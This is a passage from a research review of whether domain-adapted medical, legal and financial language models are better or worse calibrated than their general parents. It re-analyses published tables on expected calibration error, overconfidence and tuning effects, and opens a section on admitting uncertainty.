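This failure matters for calibration, because a model that keeps choosing the wrong letter with high probability is badly overconfident. Labrak and colleagues write that the extra training improved calibration in all languages, particularly English and French. But their table of results has no English column, and it shows worse calibration in Chinese. It covers seven machine translations of the tests, with expected calibration error (ECE) averaged over all ten:

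| Language | ECE of parent (points) | ECE of BioMistral (points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 16.6 | 13.9 | −2.7 |
| Chinese | 18.1 | 19.7 | +1.6 |
| French | 16.8 | 13.5 | −3.3 |
| German | 18.0 | 15.2 | −2.8 |
| Portuguese | 16.6 | 15.2 | −1.4 |
| Russian | 17.6 | 15.2 | −2.4 |
| Spanish | 16.7 | 14.0 | −2.7 |

The error fell in six languages and rose in one. Labrak and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, and four of the ten tests have fewer than 200 questions. The seven results also aren't independent, since they come from the same questions. On the Arabic translation of PubMedQA, BioMistral scored 54.5% and its parent 53.6%, so the collapse seen in English didn't occur there. The table may therefore leave out the case in which BioMistral was most overconfident.

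### Which way BioMistral's error runs

Labrak and colleagues don't report whether the models were overconfident or underconfident, but their Arabic results make overconfidence much more likely. Excluding PubMedQA, both models got about 27% of the Arabic questions right, while guessing among the four or five answer letters would get 24%. If the letters' probabilities add up to 100%, the most likely of four letters must have a probability of at least 25%. Average confidence could therefore be only slightly below accuracy, so most of a 14- to 17-point calibration error must come from confidence that was too high.

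BioMistral was no more accurate than its parent in Arabic, so its lower calibration error there suggests that its confidence fell slightly. In some other languages, higher accuracy may explain the improvement. Checking this takes some arithmetic because the open models' published accuracy figures by language seem to contain a mistake. Each language's figure behaves like an average over that language and all those listed before it. For example, one model's PubMedQA score is 16.3% in Arabic and 31.4% in Chinese, and the Chinese score has a standard deviation of 15.2 points over what should be three similar runs. Pooling the Arabic runs with Chinese runs that scored about 46.5% would produce a spread that wide.

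With the averaging undone, BioMistral is more accurate than its parent by about 2.5 points in French and between 1.5 and 2 points in German and Portuguese, with no gain in Chinese. If both models were overconfident in those languages too, better accuracy would account for most of the drop in calibration error in French and German and all of it in Portuguese. The knowledge explanation predicts this, but it doesn't fit Arabic, where calibration error fell without any gain in accuracy, or Chinese, where the error rose.

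A fall in confidence could also mean that BioMistral lost some of its parent model's assistant tuning, which further training on any raw text might have caused. Labrak and colleagues had no comparison version trained on general text that could rule this out.

The same study tested four other medical models, all descended from Meta's LLaMA or Llama 2. All four had a lower ECE than BioMistral's parent in every language, although they were less accurate in English.

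| Model | Accuracy in English | ECE across seven languages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct (parent) | 51.2% | 16.6 to 18.1 |
| BioMistral 7B | 50.3% | 13.5 to 19.7 |
| BioMedGPT-LM 7B | 45.7% | 4.3 to 5.3 |
| MedAlpaca 7B | 45.4% | 4.3 to 7.8 |
| Meditron-7B | 38.2% | 7.2 to 10.5 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 27.8% | 12.2 to 15.1 |

The table can't show how medical training changed the calibration of any of these four models, because Labrak and colleagues didn't test the underlying LLaMA models. The researchers suggest that those models were already better calibrated than Mistral. A model that is merely guessing can also have a low ECE, although PMC-LLaMA shows that a weak model doesn't always have one.

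### A comparison that reverses with the scoring rule

When the possible answers are words rather than single letters, measured confidence depends on how the tester combines the token probabilities. Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, tried two common methods on BioMistral and a newer general assistant, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The models sorted 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts into five categories: background, objective, methods, results and conclusions.

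For each category name, Rasmussen and Qin took the probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The summed score adds the logarithms of these probabilities. The averaged score divides that sum by T, the number of tokens in the name, which ranges from three to five:

summed score = Σₜ ln P(tokenₜ)

averaged score = (1/T) × Σₜ ln P(tokenₜ)

In both cases, the confidence in a category is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all five. Suppose there are only two categories. "RESULTS" has three tokens, each with probability 0.8, and "CONCLUSIONS" has five, each with probability 0.5. Summing the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.5⁵ = 0.031. The confidence in "RESULTS" is then 0.512 / 0.543, or 94%. Averaging the logarithms instead gives 0.8 and 0.5, so the confidence is 0.8 / 1.3, or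 62%. The model chooses "RESULTS" both times, but its measured confidence differs by more than 30 points.

The same thing happened with the real models. Rasmussen and Qin tested each model under six conditions, combining two prompts with three levels of numerical precision. The table gives the range over those conditions.

| Model | Accuracy, summed | ECE, summed | Accuracy, averaged | ECE, averaged |
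|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 63.2–70.6% | 0.063–0.117 | 62.9–70.5% | 0.253–0.329 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 66.0–69.8% | 0.196–0.270 | 65.9–70.1% | 0.022–0.172 |

BioMistral was better calibrated than the general assistant in all six conditions with summed scores, but worse in all six with averaged scores. Accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points, so the reversal comes almost entirely from changes in confidence.

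BioMistral's large calibration error in the right-hand column almost certainly reflects underconfidence rather than overconfidence, although Rasmussen and Qin don't state the direction. In one condition, BioMistral's accuracy was 0.705 and its ECE was 0.329. If overconfidence were the whole error, mean confidence would be 0.705 + 0.329 = 1.034, which is impossible. If underconfidence were the whole error, mean confidence would be 0.705 − 0.329 = 0.376, which is possible when averaging has flattened the probabilities.

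The other conditions support the same conclusion. With summed scores, BioMistral's ECE was never higher than 0.117, so its mean confidence was at most about 12 points above its accuracy. Its averaged scores could have been overconfident by 25 points or more only if averaging had raised its confidence considerably, but averaging generally lowers confidence, as in the example.

### How much flattening each model needed

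Rasmussen and Qin also fitted a temperature for each model, dividing all its summed scores by the number that gave the lowest log loss. A temperature above 1 means that the model's original probabilities were too extreme, or overconfident. The fitted temperatures ranged from 1.25 to 1.67 for BioMistral and from 2.2 to 4.6 for the general assistant, so both were overconfident with summed scores, but BioMistral was less so.

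Averaging divides each score by three, four or five, which is close to the divisor the general assistant needed and far larger than the one BioMistral needed. This would explain the whole reversal. Rasmussen and Qin suggest this explanation but do not test it by fitting temperatures to the averaged scores. After they corrected the summed scores, each model's ECE averaged about 0.08 on a separate sample of 200 sentences. So the models seem to have differed mainly in how extreme their probabilities were, and scaling by a single number was enough to remove the difference.

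The summed scores describe the models better, because they give the probabilities that a model assigns to the five names once the tester has excluded all other text. Averaging keeps long names from losing merely because they are long, but its results can't be interpreted as those probabilities. It is still common in practice. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), for example, calculates confidence from averaged log probabilities. A hospital testing BioMistral could find it underconfident with averaged scores but mildly overconfident with summed ones.

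Even the summed result doesn't show that medical text lowered BioMistral's confidence. BioMistral was built from version 0.1 of the Mistral assistant, not version 0.3, and the two versions were trained differently. Rasmussen and Qin also gave the newer assistant plain text instead of its chat format, which may have made it look less overconfident than it is in normal use. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that chat formats add to overconfidence, and that models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own rather than the user's.

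The choice of prompts probably favoured BioMistral. Rasmussen and Qin selected two of the 29 candidates from an automated search by how well BioMistral did on 100 test sentences, one chiefly for calibration and the other for accuracy. On these two prompts, BioMistral had a better (lower) Brier score, a penalty that reflects both accuracy and calibration, than the general assistant. On two prompts that didn't come from the search, its scores were worse, averaging 0.551 and 0.610 against the general assistant's 0.485 and 0.461. Those results cover only 200 sentences, but they make BioMistral's advantage with summed scores seem less certain.

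Replacing the category names with letters didn't solve the problem of length. Rasmussen and Qin had first asked BioMistral to answer with a letter from A to E, and in five of nine conditions it chose the same letter for all 2,000 sentences. A measure based on letters can therefore reflect a model's preference for one letter, which may have happened on PubMedQA.

### Meditron and Me-LLaMA

Meditron would give a cleaner result than BioMistral, because its parent, the base version of Llama 2, had no instruction tuning. The nearest published comparison is in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024), which tested Meditron-70B against Meta's assistant version, Llama 2 70B Chat, instead of the base model. The paper used 2,206 questions from MedMCQA and took the probability of the most likely option as the model's confidence.

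Ozaki and colleagues mainly studied what happens when the prompt includes documents. Some prompts contained a passage explaining the right answer, and others contained three passages about unrelated questions. The paper reports confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Weighting those figures by accuracy gives mean confidence to within about half a point, and subtracting accuracy from the mean gives the overconfidence gap. The results below are for documents placed before the question.

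| Prompt | Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Llama 2 70B Chat | 38.3% | 39.5% | +1.2 |
| Question only | Meditron-70B | 35.5% | 40.7% | +5.2 |
| Irrelevant passages | Llama 2 70B Chat | 32.1% | 39.0% | +6.9 |
| Irrelevant passages | Meditron-70B | 36.0% | 44.4% | +8.4 |
| Passage with the answer | Llama 2 70B Chat | 72.6% | 50.4% | −22.1 |
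| Passage with the answer | Meditron-70B | 67.7% | 50.4% | −17.3 |

When given only the question, Meditron was 4 points more overconfident than the assistant. Lower accuracy accounts for 2.8 of those points and higher confidence for the other 1.2, which is barely more than the rounding error. With irrelevant passages, Meditron was clearly more confident, by 5.4 points, but it was also 3.9 points more accurate.

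Both models became strongly underconfident when the prompt contained the answer, because their accuracy rose by more than 30 points and their confidence by only about 10. The amount of help in the prompt affected the gap between confidence and accuracy much more than the choice of model did. These figures don't suggest that training on medical papers made Meditron overconfident, but they can't isolate the effect of that training, because the assistant had instruction and preference tuning and Meditron did not.

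*Fact or Guesswork?* offers a different view of the smaller Meditron. In it, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge 3,000 short medical statements as true or false. They built the statements from a large database of medical terms, with three false statements for every true one, so always answering "false" would score 75%. Meditron-7B scored 82%, and Me-LLaMA-13B, another medical model descended from Llama 2, scored 83%.

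Li and colleagues plotted confidence against accuracy in 20 bands. They describe Meditron-7B as overconfident at confidence levels between 0.4 and 0.8, and inconsistent above that. Me-LLaMA-13B was overconfident below 0.5 but fairly well calibrated above it. They conclude that the two medical models were better calibrated than the general ones, though they give no ECE figures.

"Overconfident" here may describe a model that overestimates the chance that statements are true, even when it is underconfident in its answers. In Li and colleagues' formula, a curve compares the probability assigned to a group of statements with the share of them that are true. Suppose a model gives some statements a 30% chance of being true, and only 15% are. The curve falls below the ideal line, but the model is underconfident in its answers because it would judge these statements false with 70% confidence and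 be right 85% of the time. If the published curves follow the formula, Me-LLaMA's fault below 0.5 is of this kind. Meditron's fault between 0.5 and 0.8 would still be overconfidence, in statements it wrongly accepted as true.

Li and colleagues did not test the models from which the two medical models were trained. The open general models they tested were newer, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and all had instruction tuning, while both medical models were versions without it. The medical models' better calibration could therefore come from medical text or from the absence of instruction tuning, so the results fit the knowledge explanation and the post-training explanation equally well.

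### Confidence in newly learned facts

An average over a whole exam can also hide how a model's confidence changes on the particular facts it has learned. If a model learns that a drug causes a side effect, its confidence should rise on questions about that side effect and stay the same on others. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tested for this using copies of general models saved at different points in pretraining. It took the questions that one copy answered correctly and another answered wrongly, and checked whether the correct copy was more confident.

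Confidence only partly tracked knowledge in Marin 8B, an open general model. Wang and colleagues measured confidence as how strongly the model favoured its answer over alternatives it might have generated. On a set of *Jeopardy!* questions, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 89% of the time. This fell to 76% on questions where earlier and later copies of the model differed. Even 76% may overstate how well confidence tracks knowledge, because later copies know more. On another trivia set, a rule that ignored the questions and always trusted the later copy scored 78%.

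A model could therefore look well calibrated mostly because it is less confident on hard questions, even if its confidence is slow to rise when it learns the answer to one. Wang and colleagues studied ordinary pretraining text, not professional text, so their result is only weak evidence about medical models. Their method would suit Llama 2 and Meditron well, with Llama 2 as the earlier copy and Meditron, the medical model trained from it, as the later one. Restricting the test to questions that only one of them gets right would show whether Meditron became more confident just where it had learned something or everywhere.

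### Law and finance

No published study seems to have compared the calibration of SaulLM with that of Mistral or Mixtral, or the calibration of a financial model made by continued pretraining with that of its parent. Suitable models exist, including the well-matched pair FinPythia and Pythia, but *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models* reports only their performance on financial tasks. The extra text raised average performance by 2.8% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 8.3% for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. It also lowered the model's loss on held-out financial text and slightly raised its loss on general text. If lower loss tends to bring better calibration, FinPythia may be better calibrated than Pythia on financial text but worse on other text, and a test confined to finance would miss the decline.

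*Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that four general models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, were overconfident about law, and that Llama 2 was by far the most overconfident. It is unknown whether further training on legal text would have made Llama 2 more or less overconfident.

The closest evidence on legal text is old and concerns small classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels rather than write answers. *Parameter-Efficient Legal Domain Adaptation* (2022) compares fine-tuning on labelled examples with and without extra training on legal text beforehand. With the extra training, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.158 to 0.152 on legal questions from Reddit and from 0.243 to 0.214 on questions from Law Stack Exchange, and stayed at 0.320 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Only the change on Law Stack Exchange is larger than the variation between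 runs. LEGAL-BERT, a separate model trained on legal text, had an ECE of 0.454 on the Reddit questions, nearly three times that of the classifier without legal training, but had a lower ECE than that classifier on the other two sets. All of these classifiers were trained on labelled examples just before the test, so their confidence may depend more on those examples than on the earlier legal text.

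## Does tuning on domain questions and answers make a model overconfident?

Tuning on professional questions and answers makes some models more overconfident and others less. The clearest case of harm is the medical model UltraMedical, which was less accurate and worse calibrated than a general assistant of the same family. A broader set of medical models showed both effects. The direction seems to depend on how well calibrated the general model was before tuning, and on whether it learned anything new from the tuning questions.

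### UltraMedical and medical jargon

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general assistant, with Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a version tuned for medicine. They used two tests built from patients' records. In one, the models saw a medical term in a sentence and chose its definition from five options. The wrong definitions belonged to similar terms, so a question about the aorta also included definitions of other large blood vessels. In the other, the models judged whether a word was medical jargon, meaning a term a layperson would probably not understand.

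The general assistant got 76.1% of the 1,495 definition questions right and UltraMedical got 74.1%. That difference could be due to chance, and it shrank to 0.3 percentage points when Keng and Sun removed a line describing the model as a clinical assistant. On the 2,990 jargon questions, where guessing would get 50%, the general assistant scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%. This difference is statistically significant, and the general assistant scored higher with all five wordings of the prompt.

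UltraMedical was also the more overconfident of the two on both tests. When it gave an answer a high probability, it was right less often than that probability implied, while the general assistant's accuracy was closer to its confidence. The two models were almost equally accurate on the definitions, so UltraMedical's poorer calibration there probably comes from higher confidence.

On the jargon test, Keng and Sun looked at the questions that only one of the models got wrong:

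| | Only UltraMedical wrong | Only the general assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word called jargon | 367 | 1 |
| Jargon called an ordinary word | 1 | 196 |
| Total | 368 | 197 |
| Mean margin | 3.04 | 1.64 |

The margin is the difference between the raw scores of the two possible answers. If only those two answers are considered, a margin of m gives the chosen answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A margin of 3.04 corresponds to 95% confidence in the wrong answer, and a margin of 1.64 to 84%.

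The table also shows that the models disagreed on 565 questions, and that in 563 of these UltraMedical answered "jargon" and the general assistant did not. UltraMedical was right in 196 of the 563 cases and wrong in 367. Its tuning had made it more likely to call a word jargon, whether or not the word was. This preference for one answer could arise without any general rise in confidence about medicine.

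The labels on this test are also open to doubt. Every word in it, including those labeled ordinary, came from a collection of terms that experts had marked as too hard for readers with a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun relabeled a term as ordinary if its medical definition was close to a non-medical dictionary definition. UltraMedical's errors include calling "vaccination" and "hospitalizations" jargon, as the experts originally had. The definition test has more dependable answers, so it gives better evidence of overconfidence.

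### What the tuning changed inside the model

Keng and Sun also examined which parts of the network produced the answers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and one feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Every one of these 1,056 components adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the score of each possible answer:

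answer scores = Σⱼ wⱼ × (contribution of component j)

In normal use every weight wⱼ is 1. Keng and Sun measured how often each component would pick the right answer by itself, and then changed the weights.

On the definition test, the same four components ranked highest in both models. The rank correlation, which gives most weight to the top places, was 0.72, where 1 would mean an identical order. Removing the 20 highest-ranked components reduced both models to chance accuracy, and removing the components on one model's list had about the same effect on the other model. Tuning therefore seems to have left the knowledge of definitions in the same components. The jargon test supports this more weakly, since its rank correlation was 0.59 and the two models shared none of their top five components.

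Keng and Sun then used 1,200 other jargon questions to find better weights, leaving the rest of each network unchanged. In UltraMedical, the weights of two components that pushed strongly toward the answer "jargon" fell almost to zero. With the new weights, UltraMedical no longer favoured that answer for "addiction" and "tablet", and its accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.1%. The same procedure lowered the general assistant's accuracy by one point.

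Reweighting closed only about half the gap with the general assistant, raising accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1% compared with the assistant's 58.8%, although the paper's abstract describes this as closing the gap. On the definition test, reweighting raised UltraMedical's score by 0.1 points. The two components were also among the best at choosing definitions. The likeliest explanation is that tuning amplified signals of medical language that help a model define a word but mislead it about whether a patient would know the word. Keng and Sun report the reweighted model's accuracy but not its calibration, so the result doesn't show that these components cause UltraMedical's overconfidence. Their method also leaves out any effect a component has by changing the input to later layers.

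*UltraMedical* (2024) describes 410,000 medical instructions, some synthetic and some written by people, and 100,000 preference annotations. The developers applied instruction tuning and then preference tuning to Llama 3 models, mixing general data with the medical data. GPT-4 supplied annotations, so the models learned partly from another assistant's judgments.

UltraMedical is therefore a case of domain tuning, but its overconfidence could come from the medical content, from GPT-4's influence or from preference tuning, which may raise confidence whatever the subject. It is also unclear whether the Llama 3.1 version started from Meta's assistant or from the untuned base model. If it started from the base model, the comparison is between Meta's complete tuning procedure and the UltraMedical developers' own. Keng and Sun tried to train their own controlled version, but the results were too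 unreliable to use.

### Sixteen general and medical models

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, tested seven general and nine medical models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 100 questions from MedQA and 100 from DiagnosisQA, another medical question set. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter, counting only the five option letters. Both groups contained badly overconfident models. On MedQA, the average overconfidence gap comes to about 23 points for the general models and 14 for the medical ones. On DiagnosisQA, which was easier, it comes to about 11 and 7.

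Seven of the medical models have a general counterpart of the same family and size. The table shows each pair's results on MedQA, with the general model's before the arrow and the medical model's after it. The last column shows whether the general model appears to be the medical model's parent, based on their names and versions.

| General and medical model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) | Parent? |
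|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MedQwen2.5 | 29% → 29% | 42% → 41% | +13 → +12 | Probably |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MedLLaMA 3.2 | 54% → 55% | 51% → 58% | −3 → +3 | Probably |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MedQwen2.5 | 40% → 40% | 90% → 90% | +50 → +50 | Probably |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MedQwen2.5 | 49% → 52% | 89% → 60% | +40 → +8 | Probably |
| Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 Biomedical | 56% → 72% | 69% → 73% | +13 → +1 | Probably |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedLLaMA3 | 66% → 51% | 62% → 70% | −4 → +19 | No, different version |
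| Mistral 7B v0.2, BioMistral | 38% → 36% | 91% → 58% | +53 → +22 | No, different version |

With 100 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the small changes mean little. The changes in the larger models are too big to be explained by sampling error, and they have different causes. MedQwen2.5 7B was much less overconfident than Qwen2.5 7B because its confidence was 29 points lower. Qwen3 Biomedical was better calibrated than Qwen3 because its accuracy was 16 points higher and its confidence only 4 points higher. The 3-billion-parameter MedQwen2.5 matched its general counterpart to the nearest percentage point, so its tuning can hardly have affected these answers.

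The effect of medical tuning seems to depend heavily on the general model's calibration. The medical model was usually less overconfident when the general model was far too confident, but more confident when the general model was calibrated or slightly underconfident, as the two Llama models were. UltraMedical was compared with one of these, Llama 3.1 8B, which had no gap on DiagnosisQA and a slightly negative one on MedQA. A medical model would have had to be unusually well calibrated to match it. If Keng and Sun had chosen a medical version of Qwen2.5 7B instead, they might have concluded that domain tuning reduces overconfidence.

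We can't attribute the differences in the table to training on questions and answers alone, because Alkaeed and colleagues don't separate models by kind of training, and BioMistral's developers trained it on raw papers. BioMistral's lower confidence here is consistent with the earlier comparisons in which it was better calibrated than a general assistant under some scoring methods.

Alkaeed and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether a model keeps its answer when someone rewords the question. They had GPT-4o-mini write ten versions of each question, for example with everyday terms in place of clinical ones. Other language models and a clinician checked the 2,000 versions and accepted 1,761. Most differences between general and medical models in the same family were not significant. For Qwen3 Biomedical, the most accurate model on MedQA, 37 of 100 questions had at least one rewording that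 turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Its confidence changed by only about 7 points on average, so a user would get little warning that the answer depended on the phrasing.

### Comparisons with unrelated general models

Two further studies attribute overconfidence to domain tuning, but neither compares a medical model with the model it was tuned from. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, gave ten open models 1,810 questions from eleven medical specialties. They sampled ten answers to each question and treated wide disagreement among them as low confidence. The medical model OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate on questions about medical procedures, with 71.5% correct against 68.6% for the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B. Yet among the models that Testoni and Calixto compared in detail, it had the worst calibration on those questions, and its confidence was the least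 useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

They suggest that domain tuning often makes medical models appear overconfident, but in one of their own tests the overconfident model was the general one, Llama 3.1 70B, and not the medical one, OpenBioLLM. The test used conformal prediction, in which a tester uses a separate set of questions to decide how many possible answers a model should keep, aiming for a list that contains the right answer 90% of the time. OpenBioLLM's lists contained it 90.1% of the time and averaged 1.40 answers. Llama's lists contained it only 85.5% of the time and averaged 1.08 answers, which means Llama ruled out too many.

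OpenBioLLM-70B is derived from Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1, and its training data is undisclosed, so even a consistent difference between these two models would be weak evidence about the effect of tuning on medical questions and answers.

*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images. It is the only study in this group whose main results concern stated confidence. On 1,179 questions with fixed answers, the medical model LLaVA-Med had an average ECE of 44.28%, compared with 27.68% for the general model Molmo. Du and colleagues take this gap as a sign that tuning on medical data may damage calibration.

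LLaVA-NeXT is a closer comparison for LLaVA-Med than Molmo, which comes from a different developer and is unrelated. LLaVA-NeXT and the tested version of LLaVA-Med both use Mistral 7B as their language model, though their developers trained them on images differently. LLaVA-NeXT had an ECE of 32.70%, so its gap with LLaVA-Med was under 12 points, compared with almost 17 for Molmo. The best-calibrated of the four models, with an ECE of 25.62%, was another medical model, MedVLM-R1, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning to reason about medical images. The results fit a problem with LLaVA-Med's particular tuning better than a problem with medical tuning in general.

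### Small decision models in law and finance

Outside medicine, the closest tests use decision models. A decision model takes a question and a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each. It writes no replies, so it can't copy the tone of its training text or state its confidence in writing. But it allows clean comparisons between a general model and a version tuned for one profession.

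In *Chinese-Jev*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 322 million parameters on 10 million general decisions in Chinese, such as choosing an answer or rating a review. They then tuned separate copies of this model on medical, legal and financial decisions. Each copy forms a matched pair with the general model, because the design and training objective stayed the same.

| Profession | Tuning decisions | Accuracy, general → specialist | ECE, general → specialist |
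|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 3,000,000 | 39.77% → 87.65% | 17.33% → 7.25% |
| Law | 24,000 | 38.76% → 60.10% | 15.37% → 17.45% |
| Finance | 24,000 | 35.39% → 64.72% | 14.43% → 11.55% |

Accuracy rose sharply in all three professions. Calibration improved in medicine and finance and got slightly worse in law. Wang and colleagues don't report whether confidence was above or below accuracy, but average overconfidence can't exceed the ECE. The specialist medical model was therefore overconfident by at most 7.25 points on average, and the legal one by at most 17.45.

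The amount of tuning data can't explain the legal result, since the financial specialist had just as little and its calibration improved. These results also don't carry over directly to chat assistants. The training combined ordinary log loss with rewards based on proper scoring rules, and chat assistants are rarely tuned with anything similar to those rewards.

Kumar (2026) showed in *Honest Small Decision Models for Finance* that the kind of answer in the tuning data matters too. The study tuned nine general models, from 0.8 to 32 billion parameters, on questions about what 40 large American stocks would do over the next 1 to 21 trading days. The training answers were the real price movements up to 2023, and the test questions were from 2025. Before tuning, the models scored no better than chance, and their ECE was between 0.14 and 0.36. After tuning, their accuracy was 37% to 38%, about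 the same as always giving the most common answer for each type of question, and their ECE fell to between 0.026 and 0.044.

Kumar had also corrected the tuned models' scores with fitted temperatures, but these were only between 1.06 and 1.38, so most of the calibration probably came from tuning itself. When asked whether a stock would rise, the 2-billion-parameter model gave a probability between 40% and 60% in 99.9% of cases. It had learned to give probabilities in this range because the answers were close to unpredictable from the information it had.

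Kumar also tuned models on questions about whether a case met a written rule, with answers worked out by a program. On these questions, the probabilities became extreme, and this was justified. A model tuned on both kinds of finance question and on general decisions gave 27 of the 129 yes-or-no rule questions at least a 90% chance of "yes", and the correct answer to all 27 was "yes". It gave the other 102 a chance of 25% or less, and the correct answer to all of them was "no". But 88% of the same model's probabilities about rising stocks were between 40% and 60%.

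Like the rule questions, each medical exam question has a single correct answer in the training data. Tuning on these questions rewards a model for being certain, even if a doctor would be unsure in the clinical situation described.

Tuning on real outcomes didn't prevent overconfidence in the larger models when the market changed. In 2025, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted an average 67% chance that a stock would rise over 21 trading days, but only 48% of them rose. The model's average prediction was also higher than the 55.5% rate in the training years.

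### When the tuning data repeats what a model knows

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* why tuning on questions and answers can raise a model's confidence without raising its accuracy. Training can keep lowering the penalty by making the model more confident in answers it already had right, as with the classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied. If the model has an answer wrong, training has to change the answer, so accuracy and confidence can rise together.

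Wang and colleagues sorted questions from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them. They then tuned copies of the model on six mixtures, from all unknown to all known questions, keeping the total number the same. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions grew.

In the model tuned only on known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept rising. By the end, its average confidence was above 85% on both right and wrong answers. In the model tuned only on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Its confidence also better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. After 600 steps, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the model tuned on known questions.

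Wang and colleagues also found the pattern in Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and when they tuned Llama 3 on medical questions from MedMCQA. They didn't test any model larger than 13 billion parameters. All the models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows how further tuning affects an assistant.

The difference could also come from the model's error rate on the tuning questions rather than their novelty. The model's first choice is usually wrong on a set made up only of unknown questions, so training on that set could teach it to be less sure of its first choices in general, apart from any new facts it learns. The practical result would be much the same under either explanation.

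Leaving out questions the model already knows does not reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of them improved it on one science test and worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which teaching a model new facts during tuning led it to make up more information. Their method keeps all the questions but discourages high confidence on those the model already knows, for instance by setting the target probability of the right answer a little below 100%. On OpenBookQA, this reduced the ECE from 11.2% to 2.5%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 84.8% to 85.6%.

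Adjusting the targets also helped with medical tuning. After ordinary tuning on MedMCQA, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 16.5% on the health subjects in MMLU and 22.6% on law. With the adjusted targets, these fell to 8.8% and 14.1%, and accuracy hardly changed. But lower targets would reduce the ECE of nearly any overconfident model, so the experiment with different mixtures is better evidence for the mechanism.

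If the mechanism is right, tuning on medical questions will harm a strong general model's calibration more than a weak one's, because the strong model can already answer more of them correctly. UltraMedical fits this prediction. Its developers tuned Llama 3.1, a fairly strong model, on 410,000 medical instructions, and it ended up more overconfident and no more accurate on the jargon tests. But nobody has sorted those instructions by whether Llama 3.1 could already answer them correctly. The mechanism also doesn't explain why MedQwen2.5 7B was 29 points less confident than its general counterpart. In that case, medical tuning may have reduced overconfidence that the general model had acquired in post-training.

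The number of passes through the data should matter for the same reason, since a question that is new on the first pass may no longer be new on the second. Kumar found signs of this when tuning the nine models on a public set of general decisions. A second pass worsened calibration on unfamiliar kinds of question for eight of the nine. The ECE on those questions rose from 0.060 to 0.086 in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, even though accuracy improved.

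## Are domain-adapted models better at admitting what they do not know?

There is little evidence that domain-adapted models are better than general ones at admitting what they do not know. In the one direct comparison of a tuned model with its parent, training a general assistant on a thousand financial examples made it invent sums of money in most of its summaries. Other studies compare medical and financial models with unrelated general models, and the general models usually do better. One financial model, Fin-R1, was unusually good at naming the fact missing from a question, but the study did not test Fin-R1's parent.

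### How a calibrated model can give a flat wrong answer

Calibration describes a model's probabilities, but a user sees only the text. Suppose a model gives four possible diagnoses probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and these match how often each turns out to be right. If the model writes only the most likely diagnosis, it will be wrong 60% of the time but sound equally certain every time. The user can tell that the diagnosis is uncertain only if the model also includes words such as "possibly".

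Whether to answer at all is a further question, because it depends on what a wrong answer costs. Say that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right can expect to earn p − c(1 − p), which is positive when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Most exams deduct nothing for wrong answers, so answering raises the expected score even when the model has only a 1% chance of being right. Training that rewards exam scores therefore teaches a model to answer every question, even if its probability estimates are accurate.

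Good average calibration can also hide a failure to notice that a question has no answer. Suppose 10 of 100 questions are unanswerable, and a model answers all 100 with 80% confidence. If it gets 80 of the other 90 right, its expected calibration error is zero, even though it was 80% confident in its answers to the ten unanswerable questions. Dada and colleagues point out that real medical tasks often involve incomplete information that a model has to recognise. This ability therefore needs its own test.

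### Medical questions without a right answer

MetaMedQA tests whether models admit what they do not know by including medical questions that lack the right option or cannot be answered. Earlier work using it argued that language models lack metacognition, or awareness of what they know. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) gave MetaMedQA's 1,373 questions to two OpenAI models and asked for an answer, a confidence score and a judgment on whether more information was needed.

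| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Mean stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Overconfidence gap | +23.3 points | +6.3 points |
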